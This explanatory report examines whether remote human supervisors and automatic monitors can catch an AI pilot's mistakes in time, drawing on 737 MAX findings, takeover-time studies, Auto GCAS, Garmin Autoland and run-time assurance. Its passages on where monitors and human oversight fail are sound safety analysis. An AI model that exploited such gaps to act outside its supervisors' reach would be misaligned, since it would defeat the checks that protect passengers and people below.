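| Alerting | The system detects the problem and raises an alert | 2 s |
| Noticing | The supervisor hears the alert and turns to the right display | 5 s |
| Understanding | The supervisor works out what is happening and whether the AI is handling it correctly | 15 s |
| Deciding | The supervisor chooses a response | 5 s |
| Acting | The supervisor enters the command | 3 s |
| Transmission | The alert and the command cross the data link | 1 s |
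| Aircraft response | The aircraft moves far enough to avoid the danger | 4 s |
| **Total** | | **35 s** |

The time available runs from when the problem begins until the aircraft hits something or can no longer recover, whichever comes first. Air France 447, for instance, was probably beyond recovery more than two minutes before it hit the sea.

Suppose a cargo aircraft is 600 feet above the ground when the AI flying it misjudges its height and starts to descend at 1,800 feet a minute, or 30 feet a second. The aircraft will hit the ground in 20 seconds. The supervisor needs 35 seconds to intervene, and would still be trying to understand the alert on impact. Even a supervisor who understood the problem instantly would need the full 20 seconds for the other steps.

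If the same aircraft begins an unwarranted descent from 35,000 feet at 6,000 feet a minute, it will take 350 seconds to reach sea level. The supervisor can stop the descent after the aircraft has lost about 3,500 feet, with more than five minutes to spare. The supervisor would have much less time if another aircraft were flying 1,000 feet below, the usual minimum vertical separation at that height, because the descending aircraft would reach its level in 10 seconds.

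Multiplying the rate of descent by the time a supervisor needs to intervene gives the height below which intervention comes too late. If the aircraft descends at 30 feet a second and the supervisor needs 35 seconds, the supervisor cannot intervene in time when the descent begins below 1,050 feet.

### Why the slowest responses matter most

An average of 35 seconds can include responses that take much longer. Suppose nine out of ten interventions take 30 seconds and the tenth takes 80. The average is 35 seconds, but in an emergency that allows 60 seconds, one intervention in ten would come too late. If better displays cut the nine quick responses to 20 seconds, the average would fall to 26 seconds, but the failure rate would not change.

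Delays at different steps also tend to occur together. A drowsy supervisor is likely to be slow to notice the alert, understand it and choose a response. Adding up the average time for each step is therefore a poor way to estimate how long a bad case will take.

Real response times vary this widely. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes simulator tests by the engineers Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control of an automated car. The researchers advise designers to consider the whole range rather than the average. But these drivers faced no emergency, so some of the slowest may have been taking their time.

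### What certification rules assume about pilots

Aircraft manufacturers already rely on assumptions about how fast people respond. Under US guidance, they may assume that a pilot flying by hand will recognise a problem within one second and take corrective action within three more, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. The US autopilot rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires that a malfunction not create a hazardous deviation in the flight path, assuming that the pilot begins to correct it "within a reasonable period of time", but gives no figure for that period.

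Whether a supervisor counts as a safeguard can depend on which assumption is used. In the illustrative budget, noticing, understanding, deciding and acting take 28 of the 35 seconds needed. If those steps took four seconds, as the other assumption has it, the total would fall to 11 seconds, and the supervisor would save the aircraft near the ground with nine seconds to spare.

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed how badly the assumption can fail. MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, moved the horizontal tail at 0.27 degrees a second. According to an official review quoted by Bellamy (2019), the reasoning during certification was that the tail would move only a little over one degree in the four seconds a pilot needed to respond, and that the pilot could easily overcome this. BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet* reports that Boeing and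 the FAA considered pilots' reactions only at a slower rate of 0.20 degrees a second. They may therefore have overestimated the time available as well as underestimating the time needed.

On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, MCAS first moved the tail for nine seconds at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 2.4 degrees in total. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain began to reverse part of the movement with the electric trim switches. This was about 12 seconds after the movement started, three times as long as the guidance allowed. He may have been pulling on the control column before then, so the 12 seconds does not measure how long he took to notice the problem.

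These details of the flight come from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised Boeing's assumptions. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that set off MCAS in the accidents. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of that reading, including a vibrating control column and warnings that the speed and altitude displays disagreed. The crews of both accident flights faced all of these effects, as did the crew of the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

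The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses and require manufacturers to consider every alert a failure could trigger. It also asked for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most. In a statement on the recommendations, the NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which was the task of the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

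The FAA also commissioned a review from the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel that included NASA and aviation authorities from around the world. According to Bellamy, the panel could find no studies that supported the guidance on recognition and reaction times. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), JATR called for the FAA to update that guidance and favoured designs that remove hazards or reduce their effects, so that safety depends less on what the pilot does.

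The US Congress later ordered an expert review of the assumptions about response times. Even so, *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by the aircraft manufacturers' trade association GAMA, found no guidance on how human-factors specialists should validate assumptions about crews' responses. GAMA recommended that the industry develop a method itself, and wanted manufacturers to use representative pilots and test each failure together with its effects on the rest of the flight deck.

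The pilots in these accidents were already flying by hand. A Level 3A supervisor would start with less information, so a company would need even stronger evidence to justify assuming a four-second response.

### How quickly drivers take over

The largest collection of measured response times comes from automated driving. Researchers let a car drive itself, usually in a simulator, until the driver is asked to take over or a hazard makes it necessary. The takeover time runs from the request or hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

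*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

Several conditions that slowed drivers would also apply to a Level 3A supervisor. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took about 1.3 seconds longer than those who were not. In the few studies that compared types of alert, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. Drivers also responded about one second faster on their second takeover. Most studies tested the same people under more than one condition, so their averages are probably too fast for a supervisor who has never received a real alert.

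Drivers who take over slowly may be able to do it faster. They took an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency. The longest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seats, so average times from relaxed handovers may exaggerate how long people would need in an emergency.

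Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of .82 between the average and the standard deviation. Whatever slows the typical driver therefore probably delays the slowest responses even more. The studies' averages also left out drivers who never responded, the cases that matter most for safety. For reasons like these, the researchers warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

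Some of the studies found that drivers who had little time took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. These responses look good if the only measure is the time until the driver first touches the controls.

### How long it takes to understand

Touching the controls shows only that a driver has started to respond. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long people take to understand the traffic around them. They showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. Each video lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each video, participants placed the cars on a map of the road and indicated whether each was going faster or slower than their own.

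Participants placed the cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, beyond which extra time made little difference. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Knowing where the cars are corresponds roughly to perception, while projection requires knowing their speed, because a driver needs it to predict where the other cars will be next.

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) studied how long drivers in a simulator took to regain steady control after automation switched off. The automation switched itself off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stop drifting more than usual within their lane. After the first ten seconds or so, they steered more steadily when the switch-off came at regular, predictable intervals.

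The table below lists these results in order, along with others that Lu and colleagues cite. The times come from different experiments, so no single driver went through all the stages at this pace.

| What the driver has achieved | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Looked away from another task | 0.5 s | Gold and colleagues |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | Gold and colleagues |
| Begun to steer, brake or press a button | 2.7 s on average | Zhang and colleagues |
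| Scanned the mirrors | About 3 s | Gold and colleagues |
| Learned where the other cars are | 7 to 12 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Learned how fast they are moving | 20 s or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Regained steady steering | 35 to 40 s | Merat and colleagues |

On these figures, drivers can start steering several seconds before they know where the other cars are. In an experiment that Lu and colleagues also cite, Samuel and colleagues tested whether drivers could anticipate a pedestrian who might step into the road, and found a similar delay. Drivers who had been out of the loop needed at least eight seconds' warning to do this as well as drivers who had been in control throughout.

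Some of these measurements can replace guesses in the time budget. Looking up takes half a second instead of five, and understanding takes between 7 and 20 seconds. A link through a geostationary satellite adds at least half a second for the alert and the command together. With the other guesses unchanged, the total is between 22 and 35 seconds, still more than the 20 seconds available near the ground.

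The measured times could be longer or shorter than a Level 3A supervisor would need. Lu and colleagues' participants started with no information, whereas a supervisor might have glanced at the aircraft a minute earlier. But the participants were also alert, already facing the screen and looking at traffic in which nothing had gone wrong. If noticing, understanding and deciding took the 35 seconds that investigators allowed the crew of US Airways flight 1549, the total would be about 45 seconds.

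The supervisor of a descending aircraft may need more time than a driver taking over from an automated car, because the supervisor may have to find out whether there is a hazard at all. The driver in a typical experiment can see the hazard, such as two crashed cars blocking the lane, and knows that the automation has asked for help. Zhang and colleagues describe one review that considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. Although 20 seconds near the ground is longer than both, the driving figures don't show that the totals above are too pessimistic.

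### The argument against Level 3A

The time budget supports an argument that the safeguarded human cannot protect an aircraft in every emergency:

1. The supervisor acts in response to an alert.
2. Before the alert, the supervisor lacks current awareness of the situation.
3. Rebuilding that awareness takes time.
4. Some emergencies allow less time than this.
5. In those emergencies, therefore, the supervisor has the power to override the system but cannot use it.

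The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a useful override requires awareness. This is not always true. The operator in EASA's drone example could end the flight before finding out what had happened, if ending it was safe wherever the drone was. The argument applies when the right response depends on the situation, as it does for a large aircraft near the ground.

**A system that predicts a problem could alert the supervisor before the emergency begins.** It might give several minutes' warning of a storm across the route or a battery that is draining too fast. In the example near the ground, an alert 20 seconds before the descent would double the time available to 40 seconds, enough for a supervisor who needs 35. For cars, Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend better sensors that look further ahead, instead of attempts to make drivers respond faster.

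Early alerts work well for gradual dangers that the system can predict. They cannot help with a bird strike, a sudden sensor failure, or an error of its own that the system cannot predict, such as misjudging its height.

**The supervisor may already be paying attention.** A supervisor who already knows the aircraft's height, speed and surroundings has less to find out. Avetisyan and colleagues cite an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which drivers who took over in time had better situation awareness than those who did not. This result is consistent with awareness helping drivers take over in time, but does not prove it.

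However, a safety case can rely only on the attention that the role requires. If a company needs its supervisors to watch continuously, it is asking for something close to the active monitoring of Level 2B, and it has to show that people can sustain this for a whole shift. It would be more realistic to have supervisors watch closely during the few minutes of an approach and rest during the cruise, since they would know when an emergency would leave them the least time.

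**A better alert may shorten the search for information.** US rules already require an alert to help the crew identify the problem and determine what to do, and EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* requires the same for large aeroplanes in Europe. An alert that fully met this requirement might cut the 15 seconds for understanding to five, reducing the illustrative total from 35 seconds to 25. That would save some aircraft, but not the one with 20 seconds left. A single fault can also set off several alerts at once, as it did for the 737 MAX crews, and each may be accurate about one symptom without identifying the cause.

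The best objection to the claim that short emergencies are a problem is that the AI may handle them itself. If an engine fails just after take-off, software can lower the nose and correct the aircraft's heading in a fraction of the time a person on the ground would take to notice the alert. The supervisor's slow reaction then does no harm.

The objection is sound, but it changes what the company has to prove. The aircraft is safe in such an emergency because the AI is reliable, and the human contributes nothing to that reliability. A company that accepts this should show that the AI is safe enough on its own whenever time is short, as it would for a Level 3B aircraft, and should not count the supervisor as a second layer of protection. The supervisor's speed still matters in emergencies that the AI mishandles.

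**Even if such emergencies are rare, they may be too frequent for large airliners.** Suppose the AI mishandles one emergency in every 100,000 flight hours, and one in ten of these leaves the supervisor too little time. That would happen once in a million flight hours. A regulator might accept that rate for a small drone over open country, where a crash would probably hurt nobody. For large airliners, regulators generally expect each catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, so the rate would be a thousand times too high.

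The rarity of failures is therefore a good defence for only some operations. To use it, a company would need to estimate how often its AI mishandles emergencies and how quickly those emergencies develop. The second estimate is easy to neglect because a count of failures does not show how many seconds a human had to intervene in each one.

A supervisor who takes over late and in a hurry may make matters worse. If that is likely, it may be better that they cannot act in time. The pilots of Air France 447 turned a temporary fault into an emergency within a minute, and in Zhang and colleagues' studies, some drivers who had little time braked and steered too hard.

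Whether an override helps on balance depends on how often the AI is wrong when it raises an alert. If the AI is handling 90 of 100 alerts that leave little time correctly and 10 wrongly, a hurried supervisor who rescues half of the 10 saves five aircraft. But if the same supervisor wrongly overrides 10 percent of the 90 correct responses, and each mistake causes an accident, nine aircraft are lost, four more than were saved. With more time, a supervisor might rescue eight of the 10 and wrongly override only two of the 90, preventing six accidents overall.

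This objection is compatible with the argument that the supervisor cannot help in short emergencies, and it gives a further reason not to count on the supervisor in them. It also suggests that designers should sometimes restrict or delay an override. But a restriction that prevents nine mistaken overrides would also prevent the five correct ones, so a designer would need evidence about both kinds of override before choosing it.

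### When no alert comes

Everything so far assumes that the system raises an alert. If it does not detect its own error, the supervisor may have plenty of time to intervene but never learn of the need to.

Mutzenich and colleagues describe a British project in which automated cars had less than an 80 percent chance of detecting some road signs, mainly because of the signs' position or because plants or street furniture hid them. A missed sign need not trigger an alert, because the software has not registered a sign at all. A false identification can also trigger no alert if the software assigns it high confidence. They give the example of a trailer shaped like a large dog, which a car might classify as an animal.

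A system may also recognise the danger too late, as the software of the Uber test car did in Arizona. It took about six seconds to recognise the pedestrian, and when it determined that the car had to brake, only 1.3 seconds were left before impact. An alert at that moment would have been too late for a safety driver who needed 2.25 seconds, the average takeover time in highly urgent situations.

Without an alert, whether there is enough time depends on when the supervisor next looks at the aircraft. Suppose a supervisor checks each of several aircraft every ten minutes, and one begins the unwarranted descent from 35,000 feet at a random moment between checks. The aircraft has 350 seconds. After looking at it, the supervisor needs 28 seconds to understand, decide, act, send the command and wait for the aircraft to respond. The next check must therefore come within 322 seconds of the start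 of the descent, and the chance of that is 322 in 600, or about 54 percent. This assumes that the supervisor recognises the fault at the first look, even though the AI reports that all is well.

With an alert, the same supervisor would have had more than five minutes to spare. Near the ground, only 20 seconds are available and the response takes 28, so the supervisor would be too late even if they looked the instant the descent began. A separate detector that does not share the AI's error could raise the missing alert, but in an emergency this short it would also have to trigger an automatic response.

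## Trials of remedies

Designers can prepare for emergencies that leave the supervisor too little time to catch up by keeping the supervisor involved beforehand, making the machine quicker to understand, or having an automatic system respond instead. Researchers have tested versions of all three, but few of the tests gave professionals only seconds to handle a failure.

### Keeping the supervisor involved

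The simplest way to keep people involved is to automate less. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm like those astronauts use. Participants moved the arm by hand, moved it with the help of a guidance line, or watched an autopilot follow the line. The guidance was correct for six trials. On the seventh, it led the arm into a table, and the hazard warning also failed.

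The autopilot gave the best results when the guidance was correct and the worst when it was wrong. The guidance line helped less in normal trials but did little harm when it failed. Wickens says intermediate automation therefore involves a trade-off. Participants had only a few hours' practice, much less than an astronaut would have. Intermediate automation also cannot be used for most of the flight under Level 3A.

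A second approach, periodic manual control, keeps the automation but returns the task to the person at intervals. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with simulated flight tasks much like those in the 1993 experiment on missed failures. People who took back an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes detected more of the automation's failures afterwards. This is evidence that manual control improves later detection in a laboratory, but not that it makes emergency takeovers faster or safer. Each manual period also gives up the benefits of automation and adds two transfers of control, either of which could go wrong.

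**Adaptive automation** adjusts how much the machine does to suit the operator's state. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues tested it with 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (2019). Each controller supervised two 45-minute simulations of traffic around Munich airport, each with about 100 aircraft. In one, software did nearly all the work throughout. In the other, the automation could drop to a lower setting, at which controllers had to accept incoming aircraft and resolve conflicts themselves. At this setting, the display also highlighted aircraft they had neglected and showed them questions about the traffic.

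Electrodes on the scalp recorded the controllers' brain activity, whose slow rhythms tend to strengthen as vigilance falls. Because the pattern varies between people, a program first learned each controller's pattern from a monotonous 15-minute session, treating the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. During the test, the program calculated vigilance scores, and every five minutes the system used recent scores to choose the high or low setting.

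| Measure | Automation always high | Automation adapted to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score (1 is high, 0 is low) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of the session classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in vigilance from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, and the researchers did not test the third. Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner in the adaptive session. Their own ratings of workload and mind wandering did not differ significantly.

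The experiment shows that giving controllers more to do changed their brain activity, but not that it made them better at intervening, because the researchers could not measure performance when the automation left controllers nothing to do. The vigilance score that triggered the remedy was also the main measure of its success. Controllers may have looked at new aircraft sooner only because the lower automation setting required them to accept each one by hand.

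Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they should also have tested handbacks at random times. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether using brain signals to time handbacks works better than following a timetable. Four of the ten authors worked for the company BrainSigns and had patented the method used to calculate the score.

For a Level 3A supervisor, this remedy would have to work before the alert, because a system that changes its setting every five minutes cannot help in an emergency that lasts 20 seconds. The supervisor would also have to wear electrodes, and the system would hand over work just when the supervisor appears least ready for it. The supervisor of one aircraft in cruise may also have almost no work to take back, unlike a controller with 100 aircraft.

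Mitchell and colleagues propose organisational measures for people who oversee AI agents, such as rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their professional skills. They present no results for these measures, but the measures would suit Level 3A because they do not require the machine to give up authority. Their suggestion that software should include points of friction, which make users stop and think, is less suitable. Friction may prevent a careless approval, but it would delay a supervisor who has only seconds to act in an emergency.

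### Making the machine easier to follow

**Transparency** means showing people what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. It mainly addresses the second shortfall, poor understanding. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems.

Of the nine experiments that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement, others found no difference, and none found a decline. Only two experiments found that the extra information increased workload. Several experiments in which people had to accept or reject a machine's proposals found that transparency improved their decisions, and none found that it worsened them. Results for speed were mixed.

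The evidence is weakest for people who only monitor, as a Level 3A supervisor does for most of a shift. Only one of the six experiments on monitoring measured performance, and it found no effect. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts.

Skraaning and Jamieson tested automation displays in three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing next to each piece of equipment, and operators detected more faults and responded to them faster. In the third, automation ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays reported its activities. Operators with these displays detected fewer deviations and checked less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from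 the plant. A supervisor following both an aircraft and the AI flying it could have the same difficulty.

In another experiment in the review, airline pilots acted as ground operators, a role close to that of a Level 3A supervisor, and checked the diversion airports that an automatic planner had recommended. They checked less when they had more transparency. This may have been efficient, if the display already showed what they needed to know, or complacent.

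Transparency can also mean showing the data behind a decision. In a second experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft into conflict with a third one. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's heights in profile. They handled this first failure much better than the others and had better situation awareness.

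This evidence is stronger than most in the review because the participants had relevant experience and did not expect the failure. But they could reject the advice before anything happened, whereas a Level 3A supervisor has to respond to a manoeuvre that may already have begun.

The profile display also had an advantage over a written explanation because people could see at a glance where the third aircraft was. At about four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read. A supervisor who started reading 20 seconds before impact would have five seconds left to decide, enter a command and wait for the aircraft to respond. In one experiment in the review, the researchers blamed extra text for the increase in workload.

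A quick explanation can also be wrong. An AI that misjudges the aircraft's height might report that it is "descending normally to 1,000 feet", which would reassure the supervisor when they most need to worry. A height reading from a separate sensor would be more useful. Designers can reduce reading time further by displaying the AI's next planned action throughout the flight, so that an attentive supervisor knows before any alert whether a descent was planned. However, this makes the display more crowded, and the supervisor might watch the AI's plan instead of the aircraft.

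### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has tried both warning pilots and acting for them. Undamaged F-16 fighters kept flying into the ground because their pilots were disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to Air Force Magazine, the Air Force installed six different warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Warnings did not help pilots who could not respond, and many came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

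In 2014, the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which can take control from the pilot. It works out the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and looks up the height of the terrain ahead on a stored map. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up immediately. When that path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

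Timing is the hardest part of the design. Test pilots did not want to come within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground, so the designers set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. A pilot flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up by then, so the system would rarely interrupt. If the pilot had not pulled up, a computer would still have time to recover the aircraft, even though it was too late for the pilot to do so unaided.

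*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the FAA, lists three design principles: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. Needless activations reduce safety as well as comfort, because pilots switch off systems that annoy them. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended on few needless activations, manoeuvres similar to their own, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

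Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the test team's meeting with one pilot it saved, a trainee who had lost consciousness. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, says in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions. These figures come from the system's developers, and a count of saves does not show how often the system acted needlessly or too late. But the unconscious trainee probably would not have recovered without it.

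Auto GCAS is the only remedy here that has protected professional pilots in real emergencies with less than a second to spare. It detects the danger and controls the aircraft itself, so the pilot doesn't have to understand the situation first.

The results for light aircraft are less encouraging. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version that NASA had developed. It prevented a collision in 98.5 percent of more than 60,000 simulated cases. But in records of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have activated needlessly on over 30 percent, mainly near airports. LeClair and colleagues had few needless activations in 53 test flights with related software, but they identified critical deficiencies in it.

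Landings are a problem for Auto GCAS because a normal landing is also a descent towards the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists a requirement that the system must not activate during landings. A remote supervisor has the least time to intervene near the ground, so this protection may be unavailable when the supervisor most needs it.

### Emergency autoland

Garmin Autoland, which regulators first certified in 2020, takes over a light aircraft when the pilot may be unable to fly. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does not interact with the aircraft for a set time or if the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there while it broadcasts its plans by radio, lands and shuts down the engines. The pilot can switch it off at any point.

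Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used from start to finish in an emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine aircraft with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. They left it on because of the surrounding cloud, ice and mountains, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the "all-or-nothing" design of the emergency systems. Autoland landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

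During the flight, the system repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The controller therefore received a false explanation that no pilot could correct. This did no apparent harm, because clearing the runway was right whether or not the pilots were conscious. A Level 3A supervisor who had to choose between several responses could be misled into choosing the wrong one.

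For the rest of the flight, the pilots' job was much like a Level 3A supervisor's, because they watched a machine fly with full authority and were ready to take over. But they were on board, already alert, and had plenty of time (one announcement gave 19 minutes to landing). King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the operator as saying that the system performed exactly as expected. The event therefore shows that well-placed supervisors can sensibly leave a machine alone, but not that they could have rescued the aircraft if the machine had failed.

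Garmin (2026) announced in October that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland. Daleo (2026) notes in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that the Colorado flight was still the only recorded activation in a real emergency. With one success in one attempt, the true success rate could be as low as 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so trust in the system has to rest mainly on the testing behind its certification. Ryan (2026) reports in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* that both regulators approved the system for the PC-12 PRO in September.

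### From emergency systems to general authority

Auto GCAS and Autoland are meant to act when doing nothing would probably be fatal. If the only pilot is unconscious, a machine that lands safely nine times out of ten is a great improvement. LeClair and colleagues therefore assume that regulators will require less backup equipment in a system that acts only in emergencies. An AI at Level 3A would also be in control during the many hours when a pilot could have flown safely, so its mistakes would create new dangers as well as leave existing ones unresolved.

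Suppose aircraft need an emergency landing system once in a million flight hours, and the system fails one time in 100. Ignoring needless activations, its failures would lead to one crash in 100 million hours. An AI that flew all the time and made one fatal mistake in a million hours would cause 100 crashes over the same period. The AI needs to be far more reliable than the landing system because it is always in use.

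Emergency systems also have simpler goals. Auto GCAS has to keep the aircraft away from the ground and Autoland has to get it onto a runway, while a Level 3A system might have to weigh weather, traffic, fuel and the people below against one another. Even two narrow goals can conflict. According to Air Force Magazine, pulling up to avoid the ground could put a fighter in the path of another aircraft, so engineers who combined Auto GCAS with a system for avoiding other aircraft had to decide which command would take priority.

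Hobbs and Li point out that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning. Its record is good evidence that a machine can act faster and more reliably than a disoriented pilot, but it provides little evidence about whether engineers can predict what a learned system will do in untested conditions.

### An independent automatic overseer

Engineers can use the same approach to guard against an AI's mistakes. In **run-time assurance**, a relatively simple monitor watches a complex controller and intervenes when the aircraft is about to become unsafe. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove how neural networks will behave. Run-time assurance is also the most obvious way to build the "operational oversight system" in EASA's proposal for delegated oversight.

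*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a neural network that flies an aircraft under this kind of supervision. To prevent a collision with another aircraft, the monitor has to keep this condition true:

√(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²) − *d* ≥ 0,

where *x*, *y* and *z* are the distances between the two aircraft from east to west, from north to south and in height, and *d* is the minimum safe distance. If the aircraft are at the same height, 300 metres apart from east to west and 400 metres apart from north to south, the total distance is 500 metres. With a minimum of 450 metres, the result is 50, so they are safe. The monitor has to intervene before the result reaches zero, since an aircraft takes time to turn. It does not need to know why the neural network chose its course.

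Like Auto GCAS, such a monitor can detect a danger and respond within a fraction of a second, but it protects only against dangers that engineers have written down as conditions. For example, a monitor that checks only whether an aircraft stays 500 metres from all others would miss a serious mistake such as an AI flying towards an airport closed by a storm.

The monitor also depends on its own data. The requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* prohibit Auto GCAS from starting a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed. This rule is sensible because a system acting on false data can cause a crash, as MCAS did. But if the same failure had also misled the AI, the monitor would be unavailable when the aircraft most needed it. The system in the 2022 analysis keeps a human safety pilot as a backup to the automatic monitor, but that pilot, like a Level 3A supervisor,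 may have too little time to intervene.

Needless interventions are the other main drawback. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes that some monitors take all authority away from the pilot or controller and switch to a fixed backup manoeuvre. It describes an alternative method, for an F-16 test aircraft, that changes commands only as much as safety requires. This should interfere less with a controller that is working correctly, though an incorrect limit would still produce an incorrect command.

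The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) provides the best operational evidence for automatic overseers. However, it oversees human pilots and guards only against flying into the ground, so its record does not show that an overseer would catch an AI's mistakes.

### Judging whether oversight works

Companies also need a way to tell whether any of these remedies has worked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this standard, a higher vigilance score or a clearer display matters only if it helps reduce harm.

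The framework describes three increasingly demanding ways for people to reduce harm:

- **Handover:** the person takes over safely when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its abilities.
- **Error detection:** the person recognises when the AI is behaving wrongly and decides whether to override it.
- **Synergy:** the person corrects the AI's errors but leaves its correct actions alone, so that the two together can do better than either would separately.

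A supervisor could succeed at the first and fail at the third. The hurried supervisor in the earlier example might have taken over smoothly every time. But the AI would have done better alone, because the supervisor rescued five aircraft from its mistakes and lost nine by overriding its correct responses.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, people correct individual actions as they happen. In the systemic layer, they study records from many uses and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce laws and contracts. People in the last two layers have days or weeks to think, so they don't have to react during a short emergency. An engineer who noticed that the AI often misjudged its height over wet runways could have the error corrected for the whole fleet. But the correction would protect only later flights, and someone has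 to record the near misses.

The framework includes a template for documenting who oversees what, but a regulator would still have to decide how much harm the supervisor must prevent. Researchers could directly measure how much a supervisor does prevent by running the same emergencies with the AI alone, with a human supervisor and with an automatic overseer, and counting the accidents in each condition, including those that overrides caused.

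Such a test would be expensive even for one kind of emergency. To show with 95 percent confidence that supervisors succeed at least 90 percent of the time, a company would need 29 successes in a row. Each supervisor could be surprised only once, so the test would take about 29 supervisors and 29 long, uneventful shifts. If any supervisor failed, the company would have to run more trials.
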